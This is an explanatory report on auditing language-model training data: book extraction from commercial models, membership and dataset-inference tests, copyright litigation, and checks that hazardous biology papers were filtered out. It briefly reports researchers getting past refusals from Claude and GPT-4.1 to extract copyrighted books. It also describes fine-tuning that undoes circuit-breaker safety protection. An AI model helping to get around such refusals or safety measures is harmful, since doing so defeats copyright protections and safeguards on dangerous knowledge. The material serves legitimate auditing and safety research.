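The probability method needs token probabilities, which companies selling access to models often withhold. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues used only generated text in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). In August and September 2025, they tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models, supplying only a sentence or two from each book's opening. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book.

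In their best runs, researchers recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok continued the text when simply asked to, while the researchers had to get past refusals from Claude and GPT-4.1. This difference may matter in court, because Cooper and colleagues (2025) consider the case against a developer stronger when simple prompts are enough. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so the 4.0% does not measure how much of the book it had memorised.

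Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Llama was known to have memorised, but most attempts still recovered 10% or less of the book. They also tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had been trained, and none of the models could continue even the opening. A single book is a weak control, particularly as the models also failed on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel that is in Books3. But the positive results hardly depend on it, because the longest passage from Gemini ran to 9,070 words, and no model could produce that by predicting what an author was likely to write.

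### What "trained on" means for a recited text

Extracting a text from a model shows that the text was in the training data, but not which file it came from. Cooper and colleagues (2025) found that the seven largest models they tested had all memorised the same two regions of *Beloved*. Both regions contain famous lines that appear widely online, so a model could reproduce them even if its developer never had a copy of the novel.

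The main evidence that recitation can mislead comes from retraining experiments by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, in which models completed passages even after the researchers had deleted every exact copy from the training data. The models had to produce only 25 tokens, half the length required in the book studies. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) prepared a repeat of the experiment on OLMo 2 1B and found that many of the passages the model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate, which exist in many slightly different versions. Ordinary prose from a little-known novel has few such near-copies.

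A second experiment by Liu and colleagues is harder to dismiss. They chose recent texts that the models had almost certainly never seen, including part of a *New York Times* article, and made 2,000 damaged copies of each, for example by replacing tokens with random ones at short intervals or by switching letters between upper and lower case. After fine-tuning on the damaged copies, models could often complete the original. For one text, a model with only 0.5 billion parameters could do this even when half the tokens were random. A search of the training data for long runs of words from the original would have found nothing, so a developer could truthfully report no match.

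Cooper and colleagues (2026) reply that near-copies should count as members because the model has seen the content, even if with small changes. They count a text as a member if the training data contains any passage of the same length within a chosen distance of it. The two groups' views are closer than this exchange suggests, since Liu and colleagues say in slides for a talk on their paper that the definition of membership should match the consequences people care about.

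Which definition to use therefore depends on the claim. If the novelist argues that the model contains the novels, it doesn't matter how the text got there. If the claim is that the developer copied the books, the auditor has to rule out quotations and reviews as the source. One recited paragraph isn't enough to rule them out, but thousands of consecutive words nearly always are, because no review quotes a book at that length.

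### The O'Reilly books

Extraction would have missed *Sandman Slim*, so someone with similarly obscure books may have to rely on statistical tests. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) applies statistical tests to 34 books from O'Reilly Media, the technical publisher that Tim O'Reilly founded. Samples of the books are free to read online, and the rest of each book is behind a paywall.

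They used a test called DE-COP, which needs only a model's answers. Each question shows a passage from a book along with three paraphrases and asks which is the original. A model trained on the book should pick the original more often. The AUC measures how well the share of correct answers separates books published before the model's training cutoff from books published after it.

GPT-4o had an AUC of 0.82 on paywalled text. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised the free samples better than the paywalled text, and the much smaller GPT-4o Mini recognised neither. SSRC (2025), the council that released the findings, said in its headline that OpenAI's models had trained on non-public copyrighted content. In one version of the paper's abstract, Rosenblat and colleagues are more careful, asking only whether the models "show recognition of copyrighted content" and calling the books a small sample.

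The careful wording is easier to defend. If the 34 books were evenly divided between the two groups, the 95% confidence interval for an AUC of 0.82 would be about 0.68 to 0.96, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. A difference in publication dates between the groups is a serious alternative explanation. Newer technical books cover newer software, and GPT-4o may be worse at telling an original from a paraphrase when its training data contains little about the subject.

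GPT-4o Mini is a partial check because it has the same cutoff date. If the difference in dates made the older books easier for any model, GPT-4o Mini should have done better on them too. But a small model might be too weak at the task to show the difference. An equally capable model that had certainly never trained on the books would be a much better control, but may be hard to find.

Even if GPT-4o trained on the paywalled text, the test can't show where OpenAI got it. Someone may have copied the books to a pirate library or a public website. *idSCD* (2026), which presents another set-level test, cautions that its results are statistical evidence and not definitive proof of use, especially in legal settings. The same caution seems to apply to the O'Reilly result.

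### Estimating the fraction used

A photo agency or a newspaper may want to know how much of its archive a developer used. Tong and colleagues devised a method called DUCI for this, which starts from an ordinary membership test and corrects for its errors. In its simplest form, the correction is

fraction used = (share of texts flagged − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

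Suppose a test flags 12% of members and 5% of non-members, and it flags 85 of an archive's 1,000 articles. The estimated share of the archive used in training is (8.5 − 5) / (12 − 5), or 50%. Because the test is so weak, the margin of error is about 25 percentage points either way, even if the articles are independent and both error rates are known exactly. If the archive's style makes the test flag 6% of its unused articles instead of 5%, the estimate would be about 14% even if the developer used none of the archive.

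DUCI finds the two error rates by training shadow models, which imitate the target model and are also used by LiRA. Łapacz and colleagues estimate that training one shadow model for an image generator with 1.5 billion parameters takes more than 1,500 hours on an A100, a processor widely used for AI. DUCI typically uses five shadow models. It also needs real non-members, which claimants rarely have.

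Their own method avoids both requirements:

1. Have an image generator make an altered version of each suspect image. These versions serve as the non-members.
2. Pass the original suspect images through the part of that generator that compresses and rebuilds pictures, so that both sets carry the same artificial traces.
3. Compute several membership scores for every image under the audited model.
4. Treat the suspect set as a mixture of members and non-members, and estimate the proportion that best accounts for its scores.

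The generator has to be of a different type from the audited model. Otherwise the generated images look like members, because they resemble the audited model's typical output.

The whole process took 42.5 minutes for 1,000 images. The average errors below come from the estimator that did best on each model. On RAR-XXL, an image model, the estimates were off by 0.058 on average, so a true fraction of 50% would typically come out near 44% or 56%. DiT-RF-XL is a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise.

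| Comparison set | RAR-XXL | DiT-RF-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Real non-members | 0.059 | 0.066 |
| Generated images only | 0.061 | 0.130 |
| Generated images, with suspect images rebuilt | 0.058 | 0.219 |

The diffusion result is barely better than no test, since an auditor who always answered "half" would have an average error of about 0.25 if the true fractions were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Across five models and four estimators, rebuilding the images lowered the average error in only four of the 20 combinations and raised it in 15. These results don't support the claim by Łapacz and colleagues that rebuilding is the key to making generated images usable.

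They also left out the case in which the developer used none of the images, arguing that dataset inference already handles it. But dataset inference needs real non-members, which this method was meant to do without. With generated images alone, the method overestimated small fractions, so an unused collection might well appear partly used. Until someone tests that case, a claimant should not offer a low estimate as evidence of any use.

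The results may not carry over to text either, because these image models were trained on the same pictures many times. Estimating the fraction used in training is also less informative for a novel than for an archive, since a developer that obtained the novel's file probably used all of it.

### What courts have relied on

Courts have so far rarely dealt with membership scores. When Ahmed and colleagues wrote, two American judgments had addressed training on books, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. Both judges found that training can be fair use, with limits, and noted that the plaintiffs had brought no compelling evidence that the models could output substantial copies of their books. Cooper recounts that the judge in *Kadrey* added that harm to the market for the originals could weigh against fair use, but that the plaintiffs had not shown it.

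The later extraction results would have helped only some of these authors. Almost none of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* could be extracted, while Llama 3.1 70B memorised much of a book by Coates, another plaintiff in the same case. Cooper and colleagues (2025) conclude that class actions are poorly suited to claims about memorisation because class members must share the same basic facts. A set-level test would not solve this problem, since a few authors' works could produce a positive result for the whole class's books.

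The music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Germany, and the court found that both a model's outputs and the text memorised inside it can be infringing copies. Ahmed and colleagues cite the case as one in which simple prompts were enough to extract memorised text, and it was under appeal when they wrote in January 2026. *The New York Times* also based part of its complaint against OpenAI on outputs that closely matched its articles. The Authors Alliance reported in November 2026 that the combined suits by authors and publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending.

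The largest payment was Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of claims over pirated books, which received final approval in July 2026, according to *The Rio Times*. The claims concerned how the company had obtained its copies and had little to do with what a model could recite. Download records and file lists can show directly how each book was obtained, whether or not a model has memorised it.

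## Dangerous-knowledge sources and the problem of showing absence

A novelist's auditor looks for evidence that a developer used a text, while a biology auditor usually wants to confirm that the developer filtered out hazardous papers. Membership tests are badly suited to confirming this because their null hypothesis is that the papers were not in the training data, and failing to reject that hypothesis is not evidence that it is true. A test that flagged 5% of models at random would clear the other 95%, whatever they had been trained on.

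### What a negative result is worth

Suppose 100 developers each claim to have removed the papers on a list, and 50 of them are wrong. The auditor tests all 100 models at a 5% false-positive rate. On average, the results would be:

| | Detector with 80% power | Detector with 20% power |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who trained on the papers and pass | 10 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Developers who removed the papers and pass | 47.5 of 50 | 47.5 of 50 |
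| Share of passes that are wrong | 17% | 46% |

Before the audit, each claim had a 50% chance of being false. A pass lowers this to 17% with the stronger detector but only to 46% with the weaker one. Repeating the weaker test on the same papers adds little because the scores will be nearly the same. Raising its power from 20% to 80% takes almost ten times as many papers by the usual sample-size formula, and the list may not be that long.

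Shihab and colleagues can certify a minimum leaked share, but a minimum of zero is compatible with any amount of leakage. The biology auditor needs a maximum, which takes three steps:

1. Before testing, decide the smallest exposure that would matter: how many papers, how many copies of each, and whether summaries count.
2. Train a similar model with exactly that exposure and check that the test detects it. This model is a positive control.
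3. Report the largest exposure that is still compatible with the audited model's result.

An auditor cannot confirm a developer's claim that it removed every paper on the list, because a single remaining paper would make the claim false and no current test reliably detects one paper in a large model's pre-training data. The auditor can only support a weaker claim, such as that the developer trained on no more than a tenth of the list.

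The second step requires more than one model. If the test detects the papers in all n of n separately trained controls, the auditor can be 95% confident only that its power is at least 0.05^(1/n). One success shows a power of at least 5%, and showing 80% requires 14 out of 14. The controls also have to be exposed to the papers in the same way as the suspected exposure. A test that detects exact copies may miss summaries, and a test that detects papers added at the end of training may miss papers the model saw early on. The same approach can check tests for deletion. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses models retrained without the target data to see whether an evaluator can miss a real deletion.

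For the third step, the auditor can calculate

upper bound on the share used = (difference + 1.645 × standard error) / gap

The difference is the listed papers' average score minus the average for comparable unseen papers. The gap is how much training on every listed paper raised the average in the positive controls. With 400 listed papers, 400 unseen ones and scores measured in standard deviations, the standard error is 0.071. If the difference is 0.02 and the gap is 0.5, the upper bound on the share of listed papers the model trained on is 27%, or about 109 papers. If the gap is only 0.18, the bound is 76%. If it is 0.1, the bound exceeds 100%, so the audit can't rule out that the model trained on all 400.

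This calculation treats the gap as exactly known, so a careful auditor would report a wider bound. It also assumes that the sets are exchangeable. If the listed papers are slightly harder to predict than the unseen ones for some other reason, the bound will be too low. Shihab and colleagues note that outside auditors of a closed model generally lack suitable controls, and without them or further assumptions, auditors cannot determine the exposed share from the data.

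### The text and the knowledge

Even a tight bound on how many papers a developer used would not limit what its model could have learned. Rathi and Radford (2026) recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 learned basic French from short French phrases in English documents. An auditor with a list of French documents could have correctly concluded that none was in the training data, even though the model had learned some French. A model could likewise learn a laboratory method from textbooks, reviews or news reports without being trained on the original paper.

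*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) tested a model designed so that its developer can remove individual Wikipedia articles. To measure whether the model knows a fact, the test divides the probability of the correct answer by that of plausible wrong ones, so a result above 1 means the model favours the correct answer. The paper had to allow for the model inferring some facts in a removed article from shared knowledge or from the most similar remaining article, so a correct answer on one of these facts does not mean the removal failed.

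A model can also train on a document without learning the dangerous information in it. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They excluded medical words and phrases from what the model learned to predict but still trained it on the rest of each document. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. A membership test could correctly identify one of these documents as training data and still mislead the auditor about what the model had learned from it.

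### Testing for an entity instead of a text

Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, try to get closer to knowledge by asking whether a model has met a particular person or organisation in any text. Their test needs only the model's written answers:

1. Give the model a name and a list of related names, dates or places as clues, and ask who or what the name refers to.
2. Repeat the question with variations. The five versions of the test change the sampling temperature, reorder the clues, use different subsets of them, add them one at a time, or replace one with a false clue.
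3. Measure how similar the answers are in meaning.
4. Feed the similarities to a classifier trained on known members and non-members.

The idea is that a model's repeated answers about a person will agree on the facts if it has learned about that person, and vary if it hasn't.

The members were subjects of Wikipedia pages in the training data of OpenLLaMA. To make non-members, Zhu and Yang joined half of one real name to half of another and took each clue from a different, randomly chosen page. They combined the five kinds of questioning with four classifiers. These are the best results from the 20 combinations:

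| Entities and model | Best AUC | Most members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| People, OpenLLaMA-7B | 0.970 | 72.5% |
| Organisations, OpenLLaMA-7B | 0.892 | 26.5% |
| People, Qwen2.5-72B | 0.938 | 49.5% |

The highest AUC and the highest detection rate often came from different combinations. For people on OpenLLaMA-7B, the combination with an AUC of 0.970 detected 26.5% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. The final test had only 200 non-members, so a 1% rate is two false positives, and the true false-positive rate could be as high as 3.6%. The training data of Qwen2.5-72B is not public, so Zhu and Yang could not check its members directly.

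The non-members are a bigger problem, because an invented person's clues are unrelated, while a real person's belong together. A model could give steadier answers to coherent clues even if its training data didn't include the person, by inferring that someone linked to a university, a laboratory and a chemistry prize is probably a chemist. Qwen2.5-72B's answers sometimes described an invented person's clues as a random assortment. A fairer non-member would be a real person who became known only after the model's training ended, with clues taken from a single biography. Until someone runs that comparison, the false-positive rate for real but unseen entities is unknown.

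Developers train models to refuse questions about dangerous subjects, and a model that gives the same refusal every time is perfectly consistent. The test could therefore flag a hazardous topic that was absent from the model's training data. Zhu and Yang saw a mild form of this problem when Qwen's repeated disclaimers made its answers about invented people more alike. They tested only people and organisations, so nobody knows how well the method works for a laboratory technique. A negative result would also be weak evidence of absence, since even the best combination missed more than a quarter of people with Wikipedia pages.

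### How filtering experiments check removal

A developer's claim to have filtered its data may be narrower than it sounds. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering for "harmful content", but its examples are personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable material, and it leaves filters for specific harms to future work. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful text, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they judged whether the filtering worked.

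O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering by training models from scratch with and without text related to biological threats. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. They used a fairly harmless body of biology as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and used a language model to compile a list of terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects. The stricter filter removed any document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.4% of the pre-training documents and 9.4% of those in a later stage of training. A milder version used a second model to review the flagged documents in the later stage, which cut the share removed there to 5.0%.

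To check whether the knowledge was gone, O'Brien and colleagues used questions instead of membership scores. The standard benchmark has four options per question, so random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore made two harder tests. One dropped the questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. The other had the model judge each answer separately, so that it could not compare them. On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance, with no apparent decline in their general abilities.

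They then tried to bring the knowledge back. For comparison, they took an unfiltered model and applied circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal responses to the unwanted subjects. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, with no focus on biological threats, quickly undid this protection, so the model had evidently kept much of the knowledge. The same fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, which also held up well against fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the unwanted subjects. How quickly a capability returns therefore helps distinguish missing knowledge from hidden knowledge, which a membership test on the finished model would not do.

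But the filtered models could still use the information when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology abstracts and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well with the abstract. So a developer could remove every listed paper from training and still release a model that can help someone who finds the papers with a search tool.

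Other experiments suggest that the amount of knowledge filtering removes varies widely. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on the remaining data. Filtering cut the model's margin over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by a third. The score alone can't show whether the remaining two-thirds came from documents the classifier missed or from ordinary science that the developer meant to keep. Searching the data left after filtering could help answer that.

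Rathi and Radford measure the medical ability left after filtering by how much computing power an unfiltered model needs to match it. After they filtered medical words and phrases, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Their method acts directly on the loss, so the loss could overstate its effect, and they added exams and written questions for this reason. On the written questions, the model's answers were a tenth as likely to be correct as those of an unfiltered model.

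*DETER* (2026) appears to contradict the finding that filtered models are slow to relearn. It also uses medicine as a proxy, in models of up to about a billion parameters. Its largest filtered model matched the loss of an unfiltered one after only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly 1/3,000 of the text O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack. When the model was also trained against medical text, it needed about 2.1 million tokens. Much of the difference between the two studies may come from how they measured relearning. A model can lower its loss on medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and format, without learning enough to answer questions about them. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which tests a way to confine unwanted knowledge to removable parts of a model, likewise warns that loss may not conclusively show that a dangerous capability is gone.

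No published study appears to have applied a set-level test to a hazardous corpus. Dataset inference has been extended to other kinds of data, including tables in *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), but the filtering experiments judged removal by what the models could predict or answer. A researcher with access to the documents that O'Brien and colleagues removed could run such a test by scoring them under both the filtered and unfiltered models the group released. The two models have the same design, so the researcher would avoid the usual problem of finding a matched comparison set. If pooled scores could not separate these two models, a negative result on a commercial model would be very weak evidence that it had not been trained on hazardous documents.

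### Searching the corpus

A developer that cooperates can let the auditor search the training data directly, which is practical even at large scale. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* summary reports that the project's filter screened more than 400 million documents and added less than 1% to the compute used for training. A lookup of about 6,000 terms cleared around 90% of the documents, so a classifier had to check only the rest. Searching for passages from a fixed list of papers should be no harder, and it can show that exact copies are missing from the corpus, which no behavioural test can do.

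Reading a random sample is much less informative. If experts read 10,000 documents from the filtered corpus and found nothing hazardous, they could be 95% confident that hazardous documents made up less than about 0.03% of it. A corpus of 400 million documents could still contain about 120,000 hazardous ones.

The auditor must also look for reworded copies, translations and badly scanned versions. A classifier can help find these, but it shouldn't be the one that filtered the data. *DETER* notes this weakness in its own evaluation, where the same classifier selected the training data and defined some of the test sets, so both steps may miss the same material. An auditor can estimate how much a filter misses by running it on hazardous papers that its makers did not use to build it, and on summaries and translations of those papers.

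### Checking the training record

A clean corpus proves little if the developer trained on something else. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer hand over a training record containing the data, the code and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The auditor then makes three kinds of check.

The first uses membership scores under much better conditions than usual. For each text d, the auditor computes

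memorisation = average loss on held-out texts − loss on d

A model's memorisation of a text should rise sharply between the checkpoint just before it trained on the text and the one just after. In experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia, memorisation was highest at the checkpoint immediately after training on the text and then faded, which helps explain why tests on a finished model are so weak. Comparing checkpoints also removes much of the effect of a text's difficulty, since the text is the same each time. An auditor needs to test only about 1% of the data.

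Another check stops the developer from inventing a cleaner dataset afterwards. The developer must derive the model's random starting weights and the order of the data from a cryptographic code computed from the whole dataset. Changing a single character of the dataset would change both, and they would no longer match the checkpoints. Finally, the auditor can repeat short stretches of training to see whether they lead to the recorded checkpoints. Excluding this retraining, the checks add about 1.3% to the compute needed for training.

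These methods are better at confirming that a developer used the declared data than at showing that the developer used nothing else. The memorisation check can't detect undeclared texts if the auditor doesn't know which texts to test. Repeating a stretch of training did detect extra data when Choi and colleagues added 5% computer code to one of the 18 stretches in a GPT-2 run. But each stretch covered about 490 million tokens, so a list of 400 papers with 14,000 tokens each would add only 1.1% to one stretch. Choi and colleagues say their methods would miss a modest addition to a few stretches.

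The biology auditor has an advantage because they have a list of the texts to look for. They could compute the memorisation of every listed paper at every checkpoint and look for a sudden jump. Choi and colleagues did not test this use, and it would need a correction for checking many checkpoints and positive controls to show how small a jump it can detect. It would also work only if the checkpoints were genuine and close enough together to capture the jump before it faded.

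The method does not cover reinforcement learning, where the model's own answers become training data and nobody can fix the dataset in advance. Developers may also refuse to take part. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a similar check that a developer used no other dataset, predicts that commercial concerns will make companies reluctant to share their records. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer system that both sides trust. The developer might then have to give the auditor only cryptographic codes for the data and weights, while the originals stayed on that system.
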